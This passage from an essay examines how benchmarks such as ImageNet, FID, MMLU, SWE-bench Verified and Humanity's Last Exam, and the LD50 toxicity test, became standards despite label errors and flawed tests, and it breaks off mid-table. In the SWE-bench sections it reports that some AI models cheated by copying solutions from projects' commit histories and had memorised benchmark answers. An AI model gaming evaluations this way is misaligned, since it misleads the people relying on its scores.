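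Much of the drop was probably an artefact. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were rough estimates, and some mediocre Flickr photographs got high frequencies by luck. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, compare this with flipping fair coins ten times each, where a few will land heads every time and seem to match a coin that always does. When 40 new workers judged each image, they selected the originals 85.2% of the time and the supposedly matched images 80.7% of the time. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could not explain 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop.

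In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) found that five people trained for the task did equally well on the original ImageNet images and on ImageNetV2, while every model did worse on ImageNetV2. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore reflects a real weakness in the models, even if ImageNetV2 exaggerated the drop.

### Wrong and missing labels

Recht and colleagues copied ImageNet's labelling method, so their test could not reveal that method's faults. An ImageNet label is the search term that brought up the photograph, and crowd workers only confirmed that the photograph fitted it. They did not check whether another class fitted as well or better.

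In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) relabelled the validation set. They collected suggestions from six models, kept the original label where all six agreed with it, and sent each of the other 24,889 images to five crowd workers. The workers judged each possible label, seeing up to eight at a time. Under the new score, "ReaL accuracy", a prediction is correct if it matches any confirmed label.

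An extra point of ImageNet accuracy went with 0.86 points of ReaL accuracy among the weaker half of the models tested, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Some of the later progress came from guessing which of several correct labels ImageNet had used. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, so a model that picked among the correct answers at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. This Goodhart effect is compatible with the slope of 1.11 on ImageNetV2, because the new photographs had labels of the same kind and a model that had learned the old labelling habits would have kept its advantage.

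Even so, the ranking of models barely changed. Beyer and colleagues list 30 entries, from AlexNet to a combination of three leading models, and rescoring them with the new labels reverses only two adjacent pairs. The gaps between models changed much more. Noisy Student, for example, led BiT-L by 0.83 points on the old labels but by only 0.01 on the new ones.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong have risen. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 5,440 validation images with suspect labels and showed each to five crowd workers. For 2,916 of them, about 6% of the validation set, fewer than three workers agreed with the label. Correcting these errors did not change the ranking of models, although larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than small ones. Northcutt and colleagues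 calculate that the small ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels if mislabelled images became 6% more prevalent.

Their count misses errors that the algorithm did not flag. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to review all 50,000 images with suggestions from AI models. They judge about 12% of the labels to be wrong. A third of the images show more than one of the 1,000 classes, and 3.8% show none.

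Label errors matter more as models improve, because they account for a larger share of the remaining measured errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines a benchmark of difficult images, half of them from ImageNet. Between 42% and 48% of the five best models' errors were on images with a wrong or questionable label.

### Practical tasks

Few people need a program that recognises ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The score is useful mainly if a network that does well on ImageNet also does well once someone has retrained it for another job. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, retrained 19 networks, with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83%, on six datasets that specialists had collected for a practical purpose. They tuned each network extensively. The table gives the trend among networks above 70% on ImageNet, with every task's score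 on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Task | Gain for 10 more points on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Locating proteins in microscope images | 2.9 |
| Identifying animals in camera-trap photographs | 1.1 |
| Detecting melanoma | 0.5 |
| Diagnosing cassava leaf disease | 0.2 |
| Grading diabetic eye disease | 0.1 |
| Classifying land in satellite images | 0.0 |

Fang and colleagues checked whether flat trends meant that a task was too easy to leave room for improvement by comparing their results with those of public contests on the same data. For diabetic eye disease, the winning entry had an agreement score of 0.936. With extra data, larger images and more varied training pictures, their ResNet-50 scored 0.896 and their much deeper ResNet-152 scored 0.890. There was room to improve, but using a better ImageNet network did not help.

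Earlier work by Simon Kornblith and others had found that models with higher ImageNet accuracy also did consistently better on 12 other datasets. Fang and colleagues traced the images in all 12 to the web, the source of ImageNet's own images. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that the main ImageNet-era networks ranked in the same order when researchers trained them from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately dissimilar set of noisy web images. The essay infers that a better ImageNet model is better elsewhere too. Given Fang and colleagues' evidence, that inference is reasonable for web images but unsafe for retinal scans or satellite images.

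### Uses of a stable ranking

To choose between two classifiers, one only needs to know which is better. The choice stays the same if every model loses about ten points on new photographs, or if wrong labels lower all the candidates' scores by about the same amount. For much of the 2010s, researchers used ImageNet this way, to decide which network design to build on. BLEU was less reliable even for this purpose, since its scores contradicted about one in eight of the clear human preferences in Kocmi and colleagues' data.

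A ranking of models does not show how accurate any of them is. A hospital needs to know how many tumours a program will miss, even if that program is the best of 20. Likewise, the safer of two AI models may still be dangerous. On ImageNet, measured accuracy changed by 14 percentage points when researchers changed how they selected correctly labelled photographs.

The ranking is also less stable when the models differ in kind. Most of the networks in the early studies had learned from ImageNet's own training images and labels. Volkov and colleagues included models that learn from photographs with captions and language models that accept images. They scored them on the original labels, on their new labels and on 96,051 tight crops around single objects:

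| Model | Type | Original labels | New labels | Tight crops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-02 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 91.3 | 91.4 | 58.0 |
| EfficientNetV2 | Trained on ImageNet labels | 87.1 | 88.2 | 63.7 |
| SigLIP2-g | Image–text model | 86.7 | 89.0 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 4 | Multimodal language model | 69.5 | 74.9 | 59.7 |

With the new labels, SigLIP2-g moves ahead of EfficientNetV2. On the crops, EVA-02 falls from first place to last, behind a model that had trailed it by more than 20 points. Volkov and colleagues think this is because networks like EVA-02 are trained on whole photographs, not small, closely cropped objects. When they widen the crops to include more background, EVA-02 leads Gemma 4 again, 77.8 to 65.8, but SigLIP2-g stays slightly ahead of both.

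### Shared networks, code and data

ImageNet was a source of training data as well as a test. Developers with a few thousand medical images could take a network that had already learned general visual features from ImageNet and retrain it for their own classes. According to *Datasets*, practical applications that use the contest data often use it for this pre-training. A large body of software also grew up around ImageNet, which made it increasingly easy to develop and test new models on it. Researchers could compare a new architecture directly with earlier ones by their ImageNet scores.

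Computer vision researchers generally relied on a few datasets. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 26,691 papers on 133 machine-learning tasks from a public index. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all of a task's datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. After adjusting for each task's size and age, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, to a median of 0.60. In more than half of the computer vision communities, authors took at least 71.9% of their datasets from other tasks. Koch and colleagues acknowledge good reasons for sharing datasets, because large ones are expensive and a community needs some common ground. But they also found that most communities had created more datasets than they had borrowed, yet used the borrowed ones more.

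Beyer and colleagues published new ImageNet labels in 2020. Six years later, Volkov and colleagues found that researchers still predominantly used the original labels from 2012. Neither effort nor comparability explains this, because anyone who has a model's predictions can score them against both sets in moments and report both results, as with BLEU and chrF. Most authors who kept the original labels lost little, however, because the new ones rarely changed which of two similar networks scored higher.

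Some newer tests also reuse ImageNet's classes. Volkov and colleagues measured how often GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g contradicted an image's label when they agreed with each other. In six of these tests, this happened 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as for the same classes in ImageNet. Some of the difference may come from harder images that both models misclassify, but researchers who switch to one of these tests do not necessarily get cleaner labels.

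### The Fréchet Inception Distance

ImageNet is also built into the standard score for programs that generate images. There is no correct answer to compare a generated picture with, so in 2017 Martin Heusel and colleagues proposed comparing whole collections. Their Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) takes three steps:

1. Inception-v3, a network trained to classify ImageNet photographs, processes a set of real images and a set of generated ones. For each image, the program records the 2,048 numbers in one of the network's last layers.
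2. For each set, it calculates the mean μ of these numbers and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary together.
3. It treats both sets as bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and calculates the distance between them, where r stands for real, g for generated and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal:

FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^(1/2))

A lower FID is better. If each image were described by one number instead of 2,048, the FID would be the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If the real images have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and the generated ones have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the FID is 1. In this example, the program has produced plausible images with too little variety.

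The formula cannot distinguish between sets that have the same mean and covariance. If half of the generated images scored 3 and half scored 7, the FID in this example would be 0, although none of them would resemble a typical real image. *MIND* (2026), which proposes a replacement, notes that the covariance estimate is unreliable unless the sample contains at least about 2,048 images. *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances* (2026) notes that the method of resizing or compressing images can also change the FID, and that in extreme cases degrading the images improves it.

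Other faults come from ImageNet itself. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites evidence that the FID depends on how well the generated images match the mix of ImageNet classes, which makes it misleading for human faces. The network used to compute the FID was trained on 118 breeds of dog but only three kinds of person. In a large experiment described in *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a generator's FID was not strongly related to how well people could tell its images from real photographs.

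The best image generators now score better than real photographs on FID. Real ImageNet validation images have an FID of 1.68 when compared with the training images, while *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) lists many recent systems at about 1.5 or below. These systems still do much worse than real photographs when other networks replace Inception, so the paper proposes combining six networks, including Inception. However, *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) finds that the choice of real images still affects the result, even with a newer network or a different distance formula.

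Researchers use the FID even where they doubt that it fits. *Scaling Quantum Machine Learning without Tricks* (2026) describes it as widely adopted and applies it to small grey images of digits and clothing, while warning that it may suit them less well than colour photographs. This suggests that the researchers report it because others do. *Holographic generative flows with AdS/CFT* (2026) calls it the standard metric and adds three more in its tests on handwritten digits. At least two of these, which measure precision and recall, also rely on Inception's features, so they are less of a safeguard than measures that don't depend on the same network.

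### From classification to questions about images

In 2021 OpenAI released CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images and their captions. CLIP has no fixed list of classes. A user writes a short description of each possible answer, such as "a photo of a school bus", and the model picks the description that best fits the image. CLIP matched ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, and its developers tested it on more than 30 datasets.

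One score cannot guide the choice of an image–text model for many different tasks. *LOVM* (2023) tried to predict which model would do best on each of a range of datasets. Ranking the models by ImageNet accuracy gave the same order for every dataset, although the actual order changed from one dataset to the next. Predictions that also used text descriptions of the task captured some of these changes.

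Multimodal language models moved further from classification. People ask them to explain a diagram or read a receipt, and developers compare them on question-answering tests such as MMMU, which contains college-level problems with figures. On ImageNet's original labels, Volkov and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's accuracy at 72.5%, and Recht and colleagues measured that of VGG-19, a 2014 network design, at 74.2%. Few people would choose between the two models by these scores, because only GPT-5.4 can answer questions about an image.

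ImageNet lost its central place mainly because of this change of task. The contest ended in 2017, two years before Recht and colleagues published their results. The Max Planck Institute's essay dates the end of the ImageNet era to the rise of language models, which learn from unlabelled text and can attempt almost any task. No rival measure of classification accuracy replaced ImageNet the way COMET has begun to replace BLEU. Criticism may have encouraged developers to test on many datasets, as OpenAI did with CLIP, but a model without a fixed list of classes needs broader tests anyway.

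Researchers kept the same measure where the task stayed the same. Volkov and colleagues describe top-1 accuracy on ImageNet as still the most commonly reported metric in visual recognition, and say that it appears in virtually every recent paper on vision architectures. *MIND* likewise calls the FID the de facto standard for generated images. Both descriptions come from researchers proposing a replacement, and neither is based on a count of papers like those for BLEU. But the quantum and holographic papers, which proposed no new metric, also treated the FID as standard.

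## Exam-style benchmarks for language models

Testing a language model on exam questions takes little human work because a program can check the answers against a key. Since 2018, developers have mainly compared their models on such exams. Each exam has been the default for a few years at most, compared with two decades for BLEU.

### From GLUE to MMLU

GLUE, released in 2018, averaged a model's scores on nine English tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Models passed its human baseline in about a year. Most of the same researchers then built SuperGLUE, which kept two of GLUE's hardest tasks and added six that people could do and existing models mostly could not. Models passed SuperGLUE's human baseline in January 2021.

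By then Dan Hendrycks and colleagues had published MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), with about 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. The questions each have four possible answers, so random guessing gets about 25% of them right. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9%.

MMLU scores became a standard part of launch announcements. When Google introduced Gemini Ultra in December 2023, it advertised the model's 90.0% as the first score above that of human experts and compared it with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. But Gemini Ultra had produced 32 chains of reasoning for each question, while GPT-4 had answered directly after seeing five worked examples. Under GPT-4's procedure, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%.

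In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 100 questions from each subject by hand. They estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's questions contained an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or two correct options. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked contained an error. The corrected set is called MMLU-Redux. A model that answered every valid question correctly and was marked wrong on every faulty one would score about 93.5% on the original MMLU. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models now score above 90%. A gap of one or two points between leading models could therefore come entirely from the faulty questions.

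MMLU-Pro, which Yubo Wang and colleagues released in the same month as MMLU-Redux, was meant to be harder. They removed trivial and faulty questions, added more demanding ones and raised the number of options from four to ten. Models scored 16 to 33 points lower than on MMLU. Less successful guessing explains only a little of this. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest among *m* options scores

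k + (1 − k)/m

If *k* is 0.8, the expected score is 85% with four options and 82% with ten, so most of the drop must have come from harder questions and more tempting wrong answers.

### How saturated the benchmarks are

Akhtar and colleagues classed 29 of 60 benchmarks as saturated. They collected candidates from 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, and these reports used 190 different benchmarks. Their saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the scaled gap between the top models. The index depends heavily on how one calculates the standard error in R.

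For a score *s* on *n* questions, the usual squared standard error is s(1 − s)/n. The study divides by √n instead, because a few huge benchmarks would otherwise dominate the comparison. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives

SE = √[(0.992 × 0.008 + 0.982 × 0.018) / √500] = 0.034

R is then 0.30 and the index is 0.92, very high saturation. Dividing by 500 instead of √500 would give a standard error of 0.007 and an index of 0.14, low saturation. The last column of the table repeats this change for four other benchmarks in the study:

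| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Saturation index | Index with the usual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | 0.00 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | 0.00 |

Akhtar and colleagues tested this choice. The two versions of the index ranked the 60 benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands. The index is therefore a reasonable guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but the "nearly half" figure is much less reliable.

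Of benchmarks over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those under two, but this difference alone was not statistically significant. In a regression that included other properties, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of the number of questions follows partly from how the index is calculated, because more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. Once the analysis controlled for age, neither a benchmark's citations nor its appearances in developers' reports predicted saturation.

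Private test sets were about as saturated as public ones, but the sample had only four of them, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. Secrecy can stop a model from memorising the answers, but a model that has learned the subject will saturate a private test too. Regular updates do not always prevent saturation either, since LiveBench replaces its questions to avoid memorisation and still had the highest index in the table. Benchmarks written by experts seemed to resist saturation better than others of similar age.

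LiveBench's leading models had bunched together, with top scores of only about 79%. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to different kinds of task and found that top scores were nearly perfect on the saturated mathematics tests but levelled off far lower on most writing tests. Majumdar attributes the lower scores to questions that do not contain enough information to determine the expected answer. If this is right, a better model can earn the missing marks only by guessing what the examiner had in mind.

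### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

Programming benchmarks have the same problem when their tests accept only one particular solution. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change that passes tests it cannot see. Some of these tests rejected correct fixes, so OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

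The test soon mattered for safety as well as marketing. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that the ability to complete programming tasks without human help was a key part of the "medium" risk level for model autonomy in the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

On 23 February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting the score and asked other developers to stop too. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

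- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that a correct solution did not need. One imported a function by a name that the task never mentioned.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task had not requested.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

These were tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so the rate for all 500 is probably lower. But 59.4% of 138 is about 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole test. If none of those can be solved fairly, the highest fair score is about 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

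The second reason was that models had seen the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task did not explicitly require, and the model's written reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task, for up to 15 turns each. All three, including models from Anthropic and Google, could reproduce official fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID.

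OpenAI had little to lose by retiring SWE-bench Verified, since a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.5, held the top score. However, the examples OpenAI published implicate its own model as much as the others, and anyone can compare them with the public fixes. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose tasks are longer and more realistic and show less sign of memorised answers, as the replacement. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that leading models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated review with a final human check found that 200 of these tasks were broken, and a separate panel of engineers found 249. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

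A pass rate of 80.3% is higher than the share of sound tasks, so if that estimate is right, models must have passed at least about a third of the broken ones. Some of the hidden tests accepted incomplete repairs. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models cheated by copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

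### Harder questions and wrong answer keys

*Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE; Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) shows how the search for difficult questions can lower a test's quality. It contains 2,500 expert-written questions in many academic fields, and the best model in the paper scored 8%.

The organisers first tested submitted questions on leading models and rejected those that the models answered correctly. A question with a wrong answer key easily passes this filter, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. If experts submit 100 questions, five of them with wrong keys, and models can answer 80% of the other 95, the filter keeps 19 sound questions and all five faulty ones. Unless human reviewers catch them, the share of faulty questions rises from 5% of the submissions to 21% of the test.

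The numbers in this example are invented, but many errors did get through HLE's review. Independent checkers later reviewed all 2,500 questions, verifying 668 as written, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Much of the apparent difficulty came from errors, since eight models gained an average of 7 to 10 points on the corrected version, and 30 to 40 points on questions where the problem or answer had been wrong.

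HLE's makers have since issued HLE-Diamond. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes it as a cleaned and refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, prepared with help from research communities. HLE-Diamond was mainly a repair, as were MMLU-Redux and SWE-bench Verified. SuperGLUE and SWE-bench Pro were mainly attempts to make a test harder, and MMLU-Pro tried to do both. Repairs can fall short. SWE-bench Verified still had faulty tests even though three reviewers checked each task.

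An exam with a perfect answer key may still not measure what people want to know. A lawyer's clients need someone who can find the relevant facts in a pile of documents, and a multiple-choice law exam tests little of that ability. MMLU-Redux corrected the answers but kept the multiple-choice format. SWE-bench came closer to real work by using problems that programmers had faced, but this introduced other measurement errors. As OpenAI points out, the original programmers had settled many details in long discussions, and they wrote their tests to check one specific change.

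### Benchmarks with version numbers

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index averages a model's results on several tests, and each revision has a version number. The company dropped MATH-500 in August 2025, MMLU-Pro in January 2026, GPQA Diamond (a set of graduate-level science questions) in September and the original HLE in October. AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, was in the index for only five months.

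Version 5.0.1, from November 2026, combines nine tests. Five joined the index after January, and the other four are new editions of tests already in it. The index uses only 40 of the 70 problems in one new edition, the physics reasoning test CritPt v2, because seven leading models had solved the other 30 on all five attempts. Removing those 30 makes the test harder but no more valid. Other revisions improved the marking. For example, the company corrected answer keys in a test of long documents and gave slow but correct programs more time to finish.

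Frequent revision makes scores harder to compare over time. VentureBeat reported that the top score fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 of the index was released in January 2026, although the models had not become worse. Readers can tell from the version numbers that the two figures aren't comparable. Artificial Analysis (2026) said in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable during major launches, then released an interim version because models were improving so fast. That version also doubled the weight of private test material to 40%, to make it harder for developers to game the results.

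### Why developers switch so quickly

A few large developers publish most of the scores that attract attention, and when one drops a test, the others soon notice, whereas the habits of thousands of translation researchers change slowly. Old results are also less of an obstacle to changing tests. In the worked example, users kept the old measure partly because earlier results existed only in that form. With language models, a tester can run last year's models, if still available, on this year's exam. Artificial Analysis regraded all its models when it revised the marking of CritPt v2.

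Low cost cannot be the whole explanation, because translation researchers could calculate chrF for free and mostly did not. The larger difference is how much room for improvement the old test leaves. Translation researchers could nearly always report a gain in BLEU, since no system came near a perfect score. A developer whose model scores 99% on MATH-500 has almost no improvement left to report, so a harder test is useful even to a developer who cares little about validity.

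This incentive leads people to drop a test when scores stop rising, which may be long before or after anyone finds its faults. MMLU's errors and a corrected version were public in June 2024, but Artificial Analysis kept MMLU-Pro in its index until 2026 and then replaced it with different kinds of test. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified after progress had slowed. If scores had kept rising, developers would have had less reason to look for broken tasks, even though memorised answers would have made the scores just as misleading.

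These exams were therefore locked in only briefly, if at all, but their format has lasted longer. Six of the 60 benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' sample have MMLU or a variant of it in their names, and Artificial Analysis still bases its multilingual index on a version of MMLU in 16 languages. Its main index has moved further from the exam format. HLE-Diamond and a test of factual knowledge make up a quarter of the total, and most of the rest is longer tasks such as writing software or preparing business documents.

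## The LD50 test for acute poisoning

AI developers can drop a benchmark whenever they like, but a company that wants to sell a new pesticide has to use tests that regulators accept. For decades, the standard test for poisoning by a single dose measured the LD50 (lethal dose, 50%), the dose that kills half of the animals that receive it. Toxicologists usually state it in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so a low LD50 means a strong poison. Regulators around the world use the chemical testing guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The OECD deleted the conventional LD50 test in 2002, after toxicologists had criticised it for more than 20 years, but regulators still sort chemicals by their LD50.

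### A measure for drugs of uncertain strength

In the 1920s, manufacturers could not supply some powerful drugs, including insulin and the heart medicine digitalis, in chemically pure form, so they had to judge the strength of a batch by its effect on animals. The usual unit was the "minimal lethal dose". Trevan (1927), in *The Error of Determination of Toxicity*, showed that this term had no fixed meaning. Some authors used it for the dose that killed an occasional animal, others for the dose that killed them all. The second dose was 4.8 times the first for digitalis in frogs, and about 20 times for dysentery toxin in mice.

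Trevan, a British pharmacologist, proposed using the median lethal dose instead and abbreviated it to LD50. A tester can find it with a few doses near the middle of the range, where the estimate is also most reliable. If every animal in a group dies, the tester learns only that the dose was high enough to kill them all, and it may have been far higher than necessary. Chance still affects the results near the median. Trevan calculated that if a dose of cocaine kills half of a group of 30 mice, that dose could be anywhere from 12% below the true LD50 to 18% above it. If only five mice receive the true LD50, any number of them may die.

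The LD50 of a single substance could also change. Guinea pigs' sensitivity to the same diphtheria toxin differed between summer and winter, and mice reacted differently to the same insulin on different dates. Trevan therefore gave half of the mice a standard preparation and the other half the batch under test. If the mice were unusually sensitive that week, both halves reacted more strongly and the potency ratio between the two preparations stayed the same.

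Toxicologists later applied the LD50 to pesticides, cosmetics and industrial chemicals to measure how dangerous a substance was rather than how strong a batch was. They recorded it as an absolute figure, without the comparison that had protected Trevan's results. Sadasivan, Katsumi and colleagues (2021), in *John William Trevan's Concept on Median Lethal Dose (LD50/LC50)*, argue that Trevan's full curve of deaths against dose gives more information about a substance than the LD50 does, and that classifying chemicals by LD50 may have little relevance.

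### Test Guideline 401

In May 1981, the OECD adopted Test Guideline 401 for poisoning by mouth. Carstensen, Knudsen and Meyer, in *The regulatory use of the LD50 test*, describe the procedure soon after its adoption:

1. The laboratory chooses at least three doses, spaced so that the share of deaths rises from one to the next.
2. Staff give each dose once to five male and five female rats.
3. They watch the animals for at least 14 days, record signs such as tremors, convulsions or coma, and then dissect them.
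4. They calculate the LD50 from the number of deaths at each dose.

This test takes at least 30 rats, unless a first group survives 5,000 mg/kg, which makes further doses unnecessary. The OECD later put the minimum at 20, while the Canadian Council on Animal Care's *Acute Mammalian Oral Toxicity* uses 25.

The calculation assumes that each animal has its own lethal dose and that the logarithms of these doses follow a bell curve. The probability that a dose *d* kills an animal is then

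P(death) = Φ(b × log₁₀(d / LD50))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *b* is the slope. A steep slope means that the animals are much alike. Suppose a laboratory observes the following deaths:

| Dose (mg/kg) | Deaths | Value z for which Φ(z) equals the share of deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 of 10 | −1.28 |
| 200 | 4 of 10 | −0.25 |
| 400 | 8 of 10 | 0.84 |

A straight line through the *z* values, plotted against the logarithm of the dose, has a slope of about 3.5. It crosses zero at about 230 mg/kg, the estimated LD50. Even with 30 rats, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 165 to 325 mg/kg.

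At doses below the LD50, the slope of the dose-response curve matters as much as the LD50 itself. If two chemicals both have an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg, but one has a slope of 4 and the other a slope of 1, a dose of 300 mg/kg kills about 2% of animals with the first and about 30% with the second.

The OECD acknowledged the LD50's limits in the guideline that made it the international standard. According to Carstensen and colleagues, the guideline called the LD50 a relatively coarse measurement, useful only as a reference value for classification and labelling and as an expression of lethal potential. It added that conclusions about people were valid only to a very limited degree.

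### More precision than a label needs

In the same year, the toxicologist Gerhard Zbinden and M. Flury-Roversi published a review of the test. They argued that an LD50 is not a biological constant, because it varies with the animals' strain, age, sex and diet, with the temperature and season, and with how the laboratory houses and doses them. Larger groups of animals make one laboratory's figure more precise but do not remove these differences. *Rodent LD50 Tests*, a later review, cites the same causes and notes that values vary between laboratories.

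Zbinden and Flury-Roversi also doubted that the LD50 did much to protect people, because it was a poor guide to the lethal dose in humans and to the symptoms of an overdose. Doctors who treat poisoning need to know which organs a substance damages, and they can often learn more from a careful study of a few animals. The two reviewers wanted regulators to replace the conventional test with such a study, except in the rare cases where a precise LD50 was indispensable. Toxicologists had already made this change for dogs and monkeys, and a method for finding an approximate lethal dose with about six animals had been in print since 1943.

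Regulators mainly used the LD50 to choose a warning label. The classes that they later agreed on in the Globally Harmonised System are very broad:

| Category | LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 5 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 2 | over 5, up to 50 | Fatal if swallowed |
| 3 | over 50, up to 300 | Toxic if swallowed |
| 4 | over 300, up to 2,000 | Harmful if swallowed |
| 5 | over 2,000, up to 5,000 | May be harmful if swallowed |

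Two laboratories could estimate a chemical's LD50 at 400 and 1,900 mg/kg, an almost fivefold difference, and both would put it in Category 4. Estimates of 290 and 310 mg/kg lead to different labels, but a test with 30 rats cannot reliably distinguish between those values. The extra animals therefore made estimates more precise without changing the label for most chemicals, and the estimates were still too imprecise to reliably classify chemicals close to a boundary.

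The European classes of 1981, with boundaries at 25, 200 and 2,000 mg/kg, were just as broad. Carstensen and colleagues considered Guideline 401 technically optimal for determining an LD50, but saw no regulatory need for such an exact value. They suggested giving a few animals the lowest dose, doubling it after some hours, and stopping once animals began to die. Only borderline chemicals would need more precise tests. In the long run, they wanted a score based on symptoms to replace the LD50.

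### Mutual acceptance of data

A chemical company that agreed with these critics still had good reason to use Guideline 401. The *Decision concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data in the Assessment of Chemicals*, which the OECD Council adopted on 12 May 1981, requires member countries to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory followed an OECD test guideline and the OECD's principles of good laboratory practice. A company could run Guideline 401 once and use the result in every member country. If it used six animals and a method without a guideline, any of those countries could demand another test, and the company risked losing access to that market. This was a stronger reason to conform than the awkward review a translation researcher risked by leaving out BLEU.

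The rule was worth having. *Mutual Recognition in the Testing of Chemicals through the OECD* lists lower costs and fewer trade barriers among the rule's advantages. The rule also spares animals, because companies need not repeat a test for each country. Its drawbacks include the long time it takes to reach consensus. An alternative to the LD50 test gained the same protection only after OECD members agreed to make it a guideline, which first happened in July 1992.

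Mutual acceptance therefore explains the test's position in the 1980s better than its survival for another decade. During the 1990s, a precise LD50 let companies classify a chemical under schemes with different boundaries, a use that the test's critics had largely overlooked. OECD's *Guidance Document on Acute Oral Toxicity Testing* (2001) charts eleven of these older schemes. A chemical with an LD50 of 250 mg/kg was "harmful" under the European rules, but a scheme with a boundary at 300 would put it in a more dangerous class. One exact number was enough to classify a chemical under all eleven schemes, whereas a result such as "between 50 and 500" fitted only the schemes with those boundaries.

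Some authorities also wanted an exact figure for their own work. Regulators of pesticides and consumer products used LD50s with confidence intervals to assess risks to people and wildlife, and some calculated the toxicity of mixtures from the LD50s of the ingredients. The OECD notes that such calculations can save animals because not every mixture then needs testing.

Fear of lawsuits may also have contributed. *Rodent LD50 Tests* quotes a 1983 report in which the Humane Society of the United States claimed that companies ran the test to have evidence ready in case an injured customer sued. This was a campaign group's view of its opponents' motives, but a company would plausibly rather defend a familiar test in court than an unusual one.

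### Three ways to use fewer animals

The OECD eventually adopted three alternatives. All of them test animals in sequence, so that each result determines the next dose, and all normally use females only. The OECD gives these figures for the revised versions:

| Method | Guideline | First adopted | Animals per test | Expected deaths | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose | 420 | July 1992 | 5–7 | 1 | Range |
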